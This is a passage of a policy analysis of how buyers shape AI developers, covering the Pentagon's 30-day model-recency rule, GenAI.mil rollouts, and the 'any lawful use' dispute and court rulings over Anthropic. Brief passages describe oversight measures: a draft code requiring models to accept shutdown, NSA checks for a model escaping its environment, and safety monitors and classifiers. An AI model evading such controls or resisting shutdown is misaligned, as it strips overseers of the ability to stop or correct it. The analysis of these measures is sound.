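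Defence work can also damage a developer's standing, particularly with its own staff. Google was the Pentagon's main industry partner when Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven Smart System, began in 2017. Thousands of employees protested, and Google withdrew the following year, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. Palantir took over the work. For a time, Google gave more weight to its employees' objections than to the Pentagon's business, though by 2025 it was again accepting Pentagon money for AI.

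Access is harder to replace than prestige, because a developer can't buy the Pentagon's test data and mission briefings elsewhere. Such access matters most to a company that wants to specialize in military and intelligence work. For general products such as coding assistants, ordinary customers' data is likely to be more useful.

### What companies ask for

Companies are far more important customers than the Pentagon. InterCapital estimates that they provided about 85% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026. Their share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

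Few large buyers can dictate terms alone. Anthropic has almost 12,000 customers that spend more than $100,000 and could withstand losing most of them individually. Azhar (2026) judged in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that its dependence on a few large customers was not a major issue. Buyers have influence because so many of them want similar things, which gives developers a financial incentive to meet their requirements but does not force them to.

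Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* (2026) names reliability, security and business value as the main concerns when companies adopt AI. Cost has become another. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey measured results, so it is only indirect evidence of what companies demand from suppliers. OpenAI's Sam Altman called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Companies still spent more despite the complaints, and Anthropic's run rate rose by more than 70% in the five months after the Axios report.

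Data protection affects sales more visibly. Companies don't want a supplier to keep their confidential documents or train on them, and Mowshowitz's explanation of Anthropic's slower summer suggests that retention terms can put customers off even a leading model. But a developer that wants to monitor for misuse has a reason to keep records of what customers do. Buyers' privacy requirements can work against this safety measure, because buyers gain from privacy while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

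Some requests change only the contract. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their models produce. This promise, called an indemnity, moves a legal risk from the customer to the developer. It doesn't require changing the model, although it gives the developer more reason to prevent copying.

Companies that have built software around one model don't want its behaviour to change overnight, and developers respond to their requests for stability by offering dated versions and announcing retirement dates in advance. But these customers also move quickly to better models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, according to Azhar. That is over $50 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, more than 250 times the Pentagon's ceiling. The figure overstates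 the reward for each release, since some customers would presumably have kept paying for the older models if nothing newer had appeared. But even a small fraction of it would give Anthropic a stronger reason to release new models than any defence contract does.

### Coding and agents

Demand from companies has coincided with a clear shift in what developers sell. Patience attributes Anthropic's growth in early 2026 mainly to adoption by companies and to Claude Code, its programming tool. Blake credits coding agents, a newer model and a workplace version of ChatGPT for business customers overtaking consumers at OpenAI. OpenAI's move towards business software is more significant than Anthropic's because OpenAI became famous for a consumer chatbot. It was pursuing revenue that Anthropic had already shown to be large.

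Developers want models that program well for their own use, so we can't conclude that customers alone caused the emphasis on coding. Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which Anthropic considers necessary to keep up with its rivals. A developer with that plan would work on coding even if no customer paid for it.

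Customers probably influenced the products more than they influenced the underlying aim. A tool for internal research doesn't need administrator controls or clear invoices. Sales also pay for the computing power the research requires. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it can't pursue its own plans for long without satisfying the companies that buy Claude.

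### Buyers who ask for control

Some large companies have publicly asked for more caution. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's software suppliers. He argued that competition had led them to put new features ahead of security, and asked them to put security first. Security incidents in the preceding years had forced the bank to cut off some compromised suppliers.

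Opet described rapid release crowding out work that buyers can't easily see, which is much the same trade-off as in the multitask model. His letter was addressed to software suppliers in general rather than to AI developers. It set no date or test that a supplier could fail, so it was an appeal and not yet a purchase requirement. JPMorgan could make it a requirement by writing specific security terms into its contracts and refusing to renew with suppliers that broke them.

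Microsoft has gone further on paper, although for its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

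Microsoft is also one of the largest distributors of other developers' models, and the code doesn't bind those developers. If Microsoft made similar rules a condition for selling a model on its cloud, OpenAI and its rivals would have to accept them or give up selling to a very large number of corporate customers through its cloud. That would be a more powerful purchase requirement than most governments could set. But Microsoft competes with these developers, so it might be tempted to write rules that favor its own models.

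### The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

A buyer's weight also depends on how well it can manage without the supplier. When President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, he wrote "We don't need it", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Replacing it took the military much longer than the order implied. Emil Michael estimated that in September about a tenth of the military's classified work was still running on Anthropic's models.

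That estimate doesn't measure how well the new models do the work they have taken over, and the remaining tenth may include the systems that are hardest to change. In October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and cited reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from systems that missions depend on.

The Pentagon's security rules add to this dependence because a model must pass tests before the department can use it on a classified network. Anthropic was the first developer to pass them, so for a time the department had nothing comparable to switch to. By contrast, a company that reaches several models through one cloud platform can try another in an afternoon, though adapting its software may take longer.

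The department now has more suppliers of models, but it could replace every model inside the Maven Smart System and still depend on Palantir for the platform and its links to military data. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers' money helped to develop it. They trace this dependence to decades of outsourcing, which left the government less able to build and maintain its own technology, and to mergers, which reduced the number of firms competing for the work.

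Anthropic depends on large suppliers. Amazon and Google sell it computing power, own stakes in it and resell its models, and both work for the Pentagon. The designation covered only uses of Claude tied to the Pentagon. If it had forbidden defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, it could have cut the company off from the computers it needs to train and run its models. That would have been a far greater threat than losing a contract.

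Grogan proposes that governments stop depending on AI developers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't withdraw such a model or enforce a usage policy by cutting off access. However, the Pentagon would have to run and secure the model itself, and Grogan notes that most of the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came from China. A department that insists on the newest American models will still depend on the companies that make them.

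Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data systems that models draw on, while continuing to buy commercial technology. They accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first. But it would make the Pentagon a more demanding customer, since officials who understand a system can judge a supplier's work and realistically replace it.

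## Recency: the newest model within 30 days

A recency requirement obliges a supplier to give the buyer new models within a fixed time of their public release. Hegseth's memo of January 2026 sets that time at 30 days. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", the Department of War directed CDAO to agree with AI vendors on a delivery schedule that would make this possible. The memo does not define "latest models", "deployed" or "public release", so suppliers and officials can easily argue that they have complied.

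The newest model is not necessarily the most capable. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, an entry in Epoch AI's database of models, gives Google's model of 19 February 2026 a score of 156 on a combined index of capability. An OpenAI model released ten weeks earlier scores 157, so by this measure a buyer that insisted on the newer of the two would have gained nothing. Developers also release several variants at once, so a supplier can meet a recency requirement without delivering its strongest model. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes three variants of GPT-5.6: Sol is the most powerful, Luna is the fastest, and Terra is a compromise for everyday work. Terra is the variant OpenAI has promised for GenAI.mil.

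A security patch fixes a known flaw and leaves the rest of the product unchanged, while a new model replaces the product and may bring undiscovered flaws. The software around a model needs patches whether or not the model changes, so a fully patched system can run a year-old model.

Deployment speed covers every step between the decision to buy and daily use, including contracts, computing power and user accounts. A department could take a year to open a portal and then update its models within a week of each release, or it could open the portal quickly and let its models go out of date.

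### New models and stable ones

Hegseth justifies the rule by saying that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so the department cannot work with ones that are "months or years old". Epoch AI's rankings support the claim that models are getting smarter. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second among 162 tracked models at its release and has since fallen to a tie for 42nd among 248. Opponents can also buy many commercial models soon after release, so a military that waits a year may face people with better tools. But the memo gives no evidence that newer models are more robust, and a model with better average performance can still be worse at a particular job.

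Customers that have built procedures around a model often want to keep the version they tested rather than move to the newest one. Suppose a supply office tries a model on 200 past requests and finds that it handles 190 correctly. The staff learn to double-check the kinds of request behind the ten errors. A new model then handles 195 correctly, but three of its five errors are on requests that the old model got right. The new model is more accurate, but the staff won't know to check for those three errors until someone repeats the test.

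The Pentagon could have this problem on a large scale. Users had built more than 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*. Building an agent takes little coding experience, so many builders probably have no systematic way to check theirs after the model changes. Vincent reports that ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, also lets staff set up repeatable procedures for jobs such as filling in travel forms.

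A supplier can serve both preferences by running the old and new versions side by side for a few months. This is a burden on a government network because both versions take up approved computing hardware and officials have to keep both under review. The memo calls for "rapid model updates across all echelons" but sets no minimum period for keeping an old version available.

### How a developer could meet the date

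A developer could start on the government version before the public launch. A former defence official told Nextgov/FCW that preparing a model for GenAI.mil is "arduous" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The work includes finding computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model will use and anticipating what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could enter it or the model could escape it.

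Thirty days is short for all that work if it begins on launch day. Starting earlier means giving officials an unfinished model, and any late change, including a safety fix, could force them to repeat part of their work. It also gives the developer more to do in the weeks before launch, when its engineers are likely to be busy with final tests. Of all the ways to comply, starting early probably has the greatest effect on a developer's other work.

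Google instead sells the government much the same cloud that it sells to companies. Karen Dahut, who runs its public sector business, told Nextgov/FCW that this lets Google get its software accredited faster than competitors that keep physically separate data centres for government users. When GenAI.mil opened, Google Cloud (2025) described its commercial cloud as already authorized at Impact Level 5. Once officials have approved the cloud, they have less new infrastructure to check when a model changes. Google also promised a design that supports continuous updates, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*.

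With a shared cloud, companies may also benefit from the spillover of security controls that the government demanded. But Google had adopted the shared design by December 2025, a month before Hegseth signed the memo, so the 30-day rule did not cause it. By contrast, a defence official told Nextgov/FCW that OpenAI's engineers had to build ChatGPT Mil, the company's product for the portal, in an environment separate from the commercial model because it handles sensitive data.

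Smaller and more frequent releases might give officials less to test each time, although even a modest change in training can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected areas. Frequent releases also make it harder for the Pentagon to stay current. If a developer releases a model every 90 days and the Pentagon receives each one 30 days later, the Pentagon has the newest model for 60 days out of every 90. With a release every 30 days and the same delay, it never has the newest model, even though the supplier meets every deadline.

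Finally, a developer could delay the public launch until the government version is ready, since the 30 days start only at the public launch. This would be a strange result for a rule meant to speed things up, and it would usually be bad business. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in roughly $4 billion in sales every 37 days. If a new model added just 5% to those sales, a 37-day delay would cost OpenAI about $200 million, which equals the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement.

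Changing the label is much easier. Google's cloud service listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a "Public preview" on the day of its release, according to TechInformed. The public could already use the model, but a supplier under pressure could argue that the 30 days should start when the preview ends. Staged releases also make it unclear when the 30 days should start. Axios reports that OpenAI staggered the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request before releasing it broadly on 9 July 2026. Another part of the government was asking for new models sooner.

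### A model that the public never gets

The rule does not cover a model that its developer keeps from the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The Pentagon has barred Anthropic's products, but a supplier in good standing could also pause releases, and the 30 days would not begin during the pause. The department could use that supplier's last public model for a year while it fell further behind the supplier's unreleased models, and the supplier would still comply with the rule.

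Anthropic itself plans to keep using new models. In an experiment described in Amodei's announcement, the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. A buyer that compares its models only with those on public sale could therefore fall well behind the developer without noticing.

The wording has a safety advantage because a developer can hold back a model it considers dangerous, or postpone a launch for more testing, without missing a deadline. A developer may still be tempted to rush the government version, but the rule creates little direct pressure to launch publicly sooner.

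The memo doesn't make clear whether a new model counts as public if its developer has given it only to a few dozen chosen companies. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by asking for each model within 30 days of its first use by any outside customer. It could even ask for models that no customer has. Officials could reasonably argue that filters designed for anonymous members of the public may be unnecessary for vetted staff on a closed network. But a developer might then have to hand over a model before finishing its own safety work, which the present rule does not require.

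### What reached GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's portal is the best public test of the rule because officials announce its additions. It opened with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025, a month before the memo. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) does not name the Gemini version.

The first update that outsiders can date is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February 2026. The 30-day rule required it to be in use by 21 March. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the model on 27 April, 67 days after its release. Dahut put the delay at eight weeks. Both figures exceed the limit by almost a month or more. But GenAI.mil's users had spent several weeks with the model in preview before the announcement. If that preview began by 21 March and counts as deployment,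 Google met the deadline.

ChatGPT took much longer to arrive. On 9 February, the Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that ChatGPT would join the portal, but gave no date. Kelley and Konkel (2026) report in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that in mid-June an OpenAI official expected it in early July. It went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

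Those 203 days were spent setting up a new service, so they don't by themselves break a rule about new models. The version supplied is the better test. Vincent reports that ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4 and that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon". By then GPT-5.6 had been on general release for 53 days, so it had already missed the 30-day mark.

GPT-5.4 was at least two months old. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform* reports that federal users could already get it through Amazon's cloud services in June. OpenAI evidently had a version ready for some government customers well before the portal offered one. This suggests that much of the delay came from building and approving the Pentagon's own environment.

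Sources disagree about when Grok arrived on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. In December 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI and aimed for a first deployment in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* reported that the portal had added Grok three days before Christmas. In June DefenseScoop (2026) still described both Grok and ChatGPT as "set to be integrated", and Nextgov/FCW knew of no formal deployment of Grok by late August. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's own news service, then reported that both had joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August.

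The August date is much better supported. Breaking Defense may have mistaken the December agreement for a launch, since the same article describes the site as "now deploying ChatGPT" more than six months before staff could use it. The Department of War did not name the version of Grok in its launch announcement, so outsiders can't work out the model's age.

| Addition to GenAI.mil | Date promised | Date live | Version supplied | Age on arrival |
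|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, at the portal's opening | None | 9 December 2025 | Not named | Unknown |
| Gemini update | None | Announced 27 April 2026, after several weeks in preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67 days at the announcement |
| ChatGPT | Early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | GPT-5.4 | At least two months |
| Grok | Early 2026 | 31 August 2026; Breaking Defense gives 22 December 2025 | Not named | Unknown |

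All of this concerns sensitive but unclassified work. Breaking Defense calls clearance for secret and top secret data "a much higher hurdle", so delays on classified networks may well be longer. In July 2026 Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, planned to add more models to GenAI.mil and extend it to higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Gemini's 67 days is still far shorter than the 18 months GPT-4 took to reach Microsoft's top-secret cloud, though Gemini had to meet lower security requirements.

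### Deadlines without penalties

No supplier is publicly known to have lost Pentagon business for being late, and Google's experience suggests that lateness was not even embarrassing. Dahut told a reporter, as a point in Google's favour, that GenAI.mil's users were getting Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers". In the same article, the Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, called Google "a great partner".

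The memo's wording partly explains this. Hegseth was giving orders to his own officials and set no penalty for suppliers. The criterion also applies only to "future" purchases, so it did not automatically change the agreements the Pentagon had signed in 2025. The ChatGPT announcement in February 2026 is more revealing because it came after the memo. The Pentagon called the partnership "a direct execution" of its new AI strategy but gave no delivery date. The contract may contain one that isn't public.

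A promise of quick updates may still help a supplier win when officials compare bids. But recency probably played a limited role when the Pentagon chose Reflection, because the start-up had no public model and therefore no record of delivering one quickly after its release.

Punishing suppliers for missing the 30-day deadline would also be awkward because the government does much of the preparation itself. A developer can hand over its model on launch day and still miss the deadline.

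CDAO has little reason of its own to drop a late supplier, since its future funding depends mainly on usage and effect on missions. DefenseScoop reports that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June. Gemini was probably still the only model on it then. Since CDAO can show that growth with a model two months behind the market, it has no urgent need to insist on getting the newest model within 30 days.

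Google and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the date is a goal they can miss. They may still work towards it because faster approval brings in government users sooner, but they had that incentive before the memo. Claude is absent from the portal, so they must have learned that they can't treat the Pentagon's terms of use the same way.

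## Contract terms: any lawful use

The Pentagon let its suppliers miss the 30-day deadline, but it punished the supplier that refused "any lawful use", a contract term giving it the right to use a model for anything the law permits. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth gave officials until 8 July to add the term to every contract for AI services.

He also told the department to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military work. Tillipman thinks this phrase could cover a developer's technical safeguards as well as its contract terms. The difference between the two matters because people use the word "limits" for several things that work differently.

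### Four kinds of limit

A contract can prohibit certain uses of the model, such as mass surveillance. If the buyer violates the prohibition, the developer can object, sue or end the contract, but by then the surveillance has usually begun.

A usage policy is a set of rules that the developer writes alone, often for many customers at once, and it binds a customer who accepts it as part of a contract. Anthropic's policy partly resembles the warnings in a product manual. It covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

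A technical safeguard is software that the developer runs alongside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It works at the moment of use, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a court. The commercial version of Claude has such safeguards. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything.

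A volume cap limits how much a customer can use a model, whatever the purpose. The usual reason is that computing power is scarce or the customer has paid for a certain amount. A department with a right to any lawful use still can't send a million requests an hour if it has paid for ten thousand.

An any-lawful-use term overrides contract prohibitions and usage policies. It does not affect volume caps, and its effect on technical safeguards depends on the wording. Government lawyers blurred these differences in the Anthropic litigation when they repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 Claude refused some of the agency's prompts because the agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A broader contract would not have fixed it, because signing one does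 not change how a model responds.

### The case for the term

Officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to Congress, the courts and ultimately voters for how the military uses force. Supporters of "any lawful use" terms therefore argue that officials should make the decision when a use is lawful. The judges who ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026 wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Amodei accepted much of this argument. In his public statement refusing the Pentagon's demand, he agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

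Supporters also worry that a supplier could stop a mission midway. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael told the California court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. If his account is accurate, this would not work for an officer with minutes to decide. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

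Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military by reserving control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on, even if it never interferes. A commander who isn't sure whether a tool will be available has to plan for the possibility that it won't be. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief on the government's side.

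A common term is also easier to administer. Eight companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and if each had its own usage policy, staff would have to learn eight sets of rules. Software that switches between models would have to follow the strictest of them or track which model was handling each request.

### The case against it

The word "lawful" offers less protection than it seems to, because the government is what Tillipman calls "the first and often only interpreter in the moment" of what the law allows. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees must usually keep performing and seek relief later, normally in money. A decision months or years later can't undo a strike or a surveillance programme.

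The law may also permit things that lawmakers never considered. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers. If a team of analysts needs several weeks to combine one person's records, the agency can do this for only a few people. A model could make it practical for millions, and each purchase and search might still be legal.

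Developers have a different argument for limits on weapons. They have trained and tested the model, so they may know about failures that a buyer has not seen. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's "understanding of how these particular models behave", including their unusual cases and ways of failing. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake.

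That argument justifies a warning more easily than a permanent ban. A developer could give officials its test results and let them decide. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already run their own tests of each Claude model. The restriction should also lapse once models become reliable enough. But a warning protects people only if officials act on it, and a department under orders to move fast may ignore it.

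Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is harder to settle with tests. The company raised a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier, which is what worried Anthropic in the first place. The company told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

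A company can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it dislikes, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Both sides accepted this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and nobody disputed in court that the department could choose its own suppliers. The two sides disagreed about what else the government could do to a supplier that refused.

### The dispute with Anthropic

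The talks that began in autumn 2025 narrowed to the two restrictions Anthropic would not drop, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. In its ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based its account of these months largely on that correspondence and on undisputed facts.

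At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

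Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

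Civilian agencies that had not been negotiating over autonomous weapons acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services also cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

The formal papers Hegseth signed on 3 March were much narrower than his post on X. The designation that the California court later reviewed excluded Anthropic from supplying certain national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Government lawyers told that court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security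 system, unless the department separately forbade it. Companies that had read only Hegseth's post had reason to think all their dealings with Anthropic were at risk.

Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He cited Anthropic's insistence on limits stricter than the law and the "approval role" it had supposedly demanded. He also complained of its increasingly "hostile manner through the press" and said that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal by the small news site Bot Mutiny, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in it. Before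 the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was an unacceptable danger. The email makes more sense if the designation was meant to pressure the company, though Michael may also have believed that a signed term would remove the danger.

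### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress had assigned disputes under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue both there and in San Francisco.

The company had more success in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction. It took effect on 2 April, and the government appealed, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

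On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company did not fit the definition in the law at issue, Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude once the military was running it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

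Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law also requires officials to decide that no milder measure is reasonably available, but she found nothing in the record to show which ones they had considered. Her ruling blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. But the second designation remained, and in early September Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

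The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers "any person", not just an adversary, who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The judges wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

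Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. This reply depends on the Pentagon wanting new models. If the Pentagon were content with an old version, it could test and run that version, and Anthropic couldn't change it. By asking for each new model soon after release, the Pentagon gives its suppliers more opportunities to change how its tools behave.

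Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, similarly argues that the court turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

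The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply chain risk, because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

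Evidence supports both accounts. The Pentagon had demanded permission for all lawful uses in autumn 2025, before most of the public argument, so Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from it. The refusal doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor couldn't use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics and its "arrogance" in the posts announcing those wider bans, which supports Lin's finding of retaliation.

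On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

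Meanwhile, suppliers have to plan around the September decision, which lets the department exclude a developer for enforcing contract limits that the department dislikes.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. They had negotiated it in a few days, while the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were failing. Altman said he shared Anthropic's concerns about domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI dealt with them differently.

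Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions written into the contract in its own words. OpenAI accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, and its contract refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance, autonomous weapons and the military's role in domestic law enforcement. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules "as they exist today". If that wording works as OpenAI intends, a later, looser policy on autonomous weapons would not widen what the Pentagon may do with its models. Tillipman points out that the public can't check this without the full agreement.

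The deal provoked a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Altman admitted that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and asked Michael to rework the contract. By 2 March they had agreed on new language, but neither side had formally signed it when Axios published *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*.

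Under the new text, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban extends to deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. The original contract had mentioned only "private information", which might not have covered the location records, browsing histories and financial data that brokers sell. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

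Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the amended wording. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may make the prohibition depend on the government's own reading of those laws, and the word "intentionally" could allow surveillance that officials describe as a by-product of something else. If an analyst asked the model to map the contacts of a suspect abroad and the answer included detailed profiles of 50 Americans, the department could say it had intended only to investigate the foreigner. Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to cover such foreseeable results or adding procedures that apply whenever they occur.

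OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards, which it calls a "safety stack". OpenAI says that the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, that OpenAI controls access and monitoring, and that employees with security clearances oversee the work. OpenAI can also run and update classifiers, programs that check whether a use crosses one of its limits. These safeguards could prevent a forbidden use, whereas a contract clause mostly lets the developer object afterwards. However, Tillipman asks which would prevail if the safety stack blocked something that "any lawful use" permits, and the published terms don't settle this.

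On paper, OpenAI kept more technical power over military use than Anthropic had, since Anthropic couldn't see or block the Pentagon's prompts. If officials had feared only that a supplier might interrupt a mission, they should have been at least as worried about OpenAI. Tillipman's more convincing explanation for their greater concern about Anthropic is that OpenAI left the government to interpret the limits, while Anthropic wanted the power to enforce its own. She also thinks the government believed that OpenAI's terms removed the danger of interruption.

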